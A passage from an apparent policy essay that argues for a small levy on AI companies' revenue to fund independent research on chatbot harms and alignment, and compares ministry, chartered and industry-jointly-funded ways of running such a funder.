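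| How many users are severely dependent on a chatbot? | Months | A survey repeated every few months |
| How often does one model reinforce a user's delusions? | Until the company changes the model | The same test on every new release |

The last two questions need ongoing measurement, like the national survey that tracked lead in Americans' blood. A single grant would produce one figure that soon went out of date, while repeated surveys would show whether things were getting better or worse. Each round would need about 3,800 users to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in severe dependence from 2 to 3 per cent. At $50 a person (an invented price), four rounds would cost about $760,000 a year.

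Some research can also move faster than PCORI's. Britain's publicly funded RECOVERY trial began enrolling hospital patients with Covid-19 in March 2020. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, an old off-patent steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. The trial was fast because it used a simple design, ran in many hospitals at once, and could measure survival within weeks. An AI funder could start studies quickly by approving teams, ethics plans and schools before a question becomes urgent, though a study of how a year of chatbot use affects teenagers would still need a year of follow-up.

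Researchers also need old models to stay available, because they can't repeat an experiment on a system the company has switched off. According to Longpre and colleagues, rigorous testing requires access to a version that doesn't change. A funder could ask companies to keep each major version available to approved researchers for, say, three years.

### What a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its November securities filing. An earmarked levy of 0.1 per cent would have raised $17 million that quarter, or about $68 million a year if revenue stayed the same. If the company passed the whole cost on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would go up by two cents.

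| Source of research money | Amount |
|---|---|
| 0.1% levy on Anthropic alone | $68 million a year |
| EPA's current grant to the Health Effects Institute | $3 million a year |
| Alignment Project, first round | About $36 million in total |
| PCORI and the US health department, comparative research | About $517 million a year |
| Coefficient Giving, expected for 2026 | More than $1 billion |

The PCORI row shows the yearly average of the $3.1 billion that GAO counted for fiscal years 2019 to 2024. A levy on Anthropic alone would have to be about 0.76 per cent to match it, though including other companies would allow a lower rate. PCORI's aspirin trials cost $900 to $1,200 per patient. At those prices, the trial of 2,400 teenagers would cost between $2.2 million and $2.9 million, so even a levy that raised $68 million a year could pay for more than 20 like it annually. Trials with teenagers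 may well cost more, because researchers need parents' consent and have to keep in touch with families for a year.

The levy should apply to revenue rather than profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter, so it would have owed nothing under a tax on profits. AI revenue is harder to define for a company such as Google, which builds AI into products it also sells without AI. A company may also sell its model through a cloud provider, and lawmakers would have to decide which of them owes the levy.

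A single country could not collect the full amount either. If 5 per cent of Anthropic's sales were in Britain (another invented figure), a British levy would raise $3.4 million a year from the company, about enough for one trial of the chatbot limit. The income would also be unstable. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, so the levy's yield would have grown twelvefold since then. No funder can find twelve times as many good studies that quickly, and an equally fast fall would leave long trials without money. The law should therefore let the funder save in good years. It should also protect those savings, since officials in Italy and California held back or diverted research money raised by levies.

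### Three ways to set up a funder

A government could run the programme from a ministry, as Britain does with AISI. It could charter a separate body with its own income, like PCORI. Or it could share the cost with industry through a body insulated from industry influence, like the Health Effects Institute.

| | Office in a ministry | Chartered body with its own income | Institute funded jointly with industry |
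|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because ministers control it and may want companies' cooperation | Strong, if its own board chooses the studies | Good while both sides need results that the other will believe |
| Expertise | Strong, if the same office tests models | It must hire its own specialists | Strong, since company engineers can explain their systems |
| Access | By agreement with companies | None unless a law provides it | Probably the best, but companies can withdraw it |
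| Speed | Fast when ministers are keen | Slower, if the law requires public consultation | Slow when sponsors disagree |
| Survival | Ministers can end it quickly | Safest, until its funding law expires | Either side can leave |

People have proposed versions of each for AI or social media. Longpre and colleagues come closest to the first by suggesting that NAIRR oversee access. They want a government programme involved because companies tend to favour researchers they already know. Their proposal covers access but does not include a new source of research money.

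A cross-party group of British MPs proposed something like the second in 2019. The group wanted a levy of 0.5 per cent on social media companies' profits to pay for a "Social Media Health Alliance", which would fund research, education and clearer guidance for the public. It argued that evidence about young people's mental health was too thin and that the companies should help pay to improve it. Parliament did not adopt the levy.

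Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed a version of the third in 2018. Their project, Social Science One, was meant to resolve a conflict between companies, which would not share data with academics who could publish anything, and academics, who could not accept a company's control over their findings. A panel of senior academics would see Facebook's information in confidence and choose the projects. Charitable foundations would pay, and the researchers could publish without Facebook's approval.

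The firewall protected the findings but could not make Facebook deliver the data. The main data set arrived in 2020, more than a year late, after some of the foundations had threatened to leave. In 2021 researchers learned that it omitted about half of Facebook's American users. Facebook called this an error and apologised. Carmakers had a legal reason to support the Health Effects Institute. Without a similar law, an AI institute would depend on the goodwill of AI companies.

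For alignment research, an office in a ministry or a joint institute may be enough, since companies want many of the same answers. The chartered body matters more for research on harm to users. That body would also need a legal right to data, and it could copy the Health Effects Institute's rule of publishing every result. PCORI's survival suggests independence from a government department is worth having, even if a hostile legislature could still close the body.

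### Would something else work better?

Governments buy AI, use it for defence and policing, and want its makers to invest in their countries. A public funder might therefore avoid studying a welfare office's chatbot, just as a company avoids studying its own. A charter can reduce this risk by letting several bodies appoint the board and by stating that government uses of AI are within the funder's remit. It can't remove the risk, which is one reason to want private funders as well.

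Philanthropists can act faster, as Coefficient Giving did when it funded Resolution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. For every $100 billion the company is worth, that stake is worth $5 billion, or about 73 years of the levy. But the stake would lose value if research damaged Anthropic's business, unless the fund had already sold its shares. Donors can also lose interest, which makes them a poor source of money for a survey that has to run for decades. Philanthropy is better suited to urgent questions and to unusual ideas that a public panel might reject.

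A regulator could order companies to produce the evidence. In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled that TikTok, X and Meta must give Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, "vast quantitative data" on their moderation of harmful content. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*, calls it the first legal test of Ofcom's power to demand such data. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reports that X had called the demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator.

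The ruling shows that companies can be made to hand over records, which a funder could not achieve with grants. But a regulator collects data to enforce existing rules, and outside researchers may never see it. If the law required companies to run the studies, they would choose the methods and analyse the results, as pesticide makers do when they test their own products. It would be better for a regulator to obtain the data and a separate funder to choose the researchers. The psychologist could then study the company's conversations in a secure facility, under rules the company had not written.

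Public grants could replace private money. If private donors would have paid for half of the research that a $68 million fund supports, the fund would directly add only $34 million of new research. The donors might spend the $34 million they saved on different safety research or on something else. Companies might also cut their own safety teams and point to the levy as their contribution.

The fund could limit this by concentrating on questions that companies and donors have turned down, and by asking applicants where else they have applied. If most of the projects it rejected went ahead anyway, the fund would be choosing the wrong kind of research. The law could stop companies from counting the levy towards safety work they must already do.
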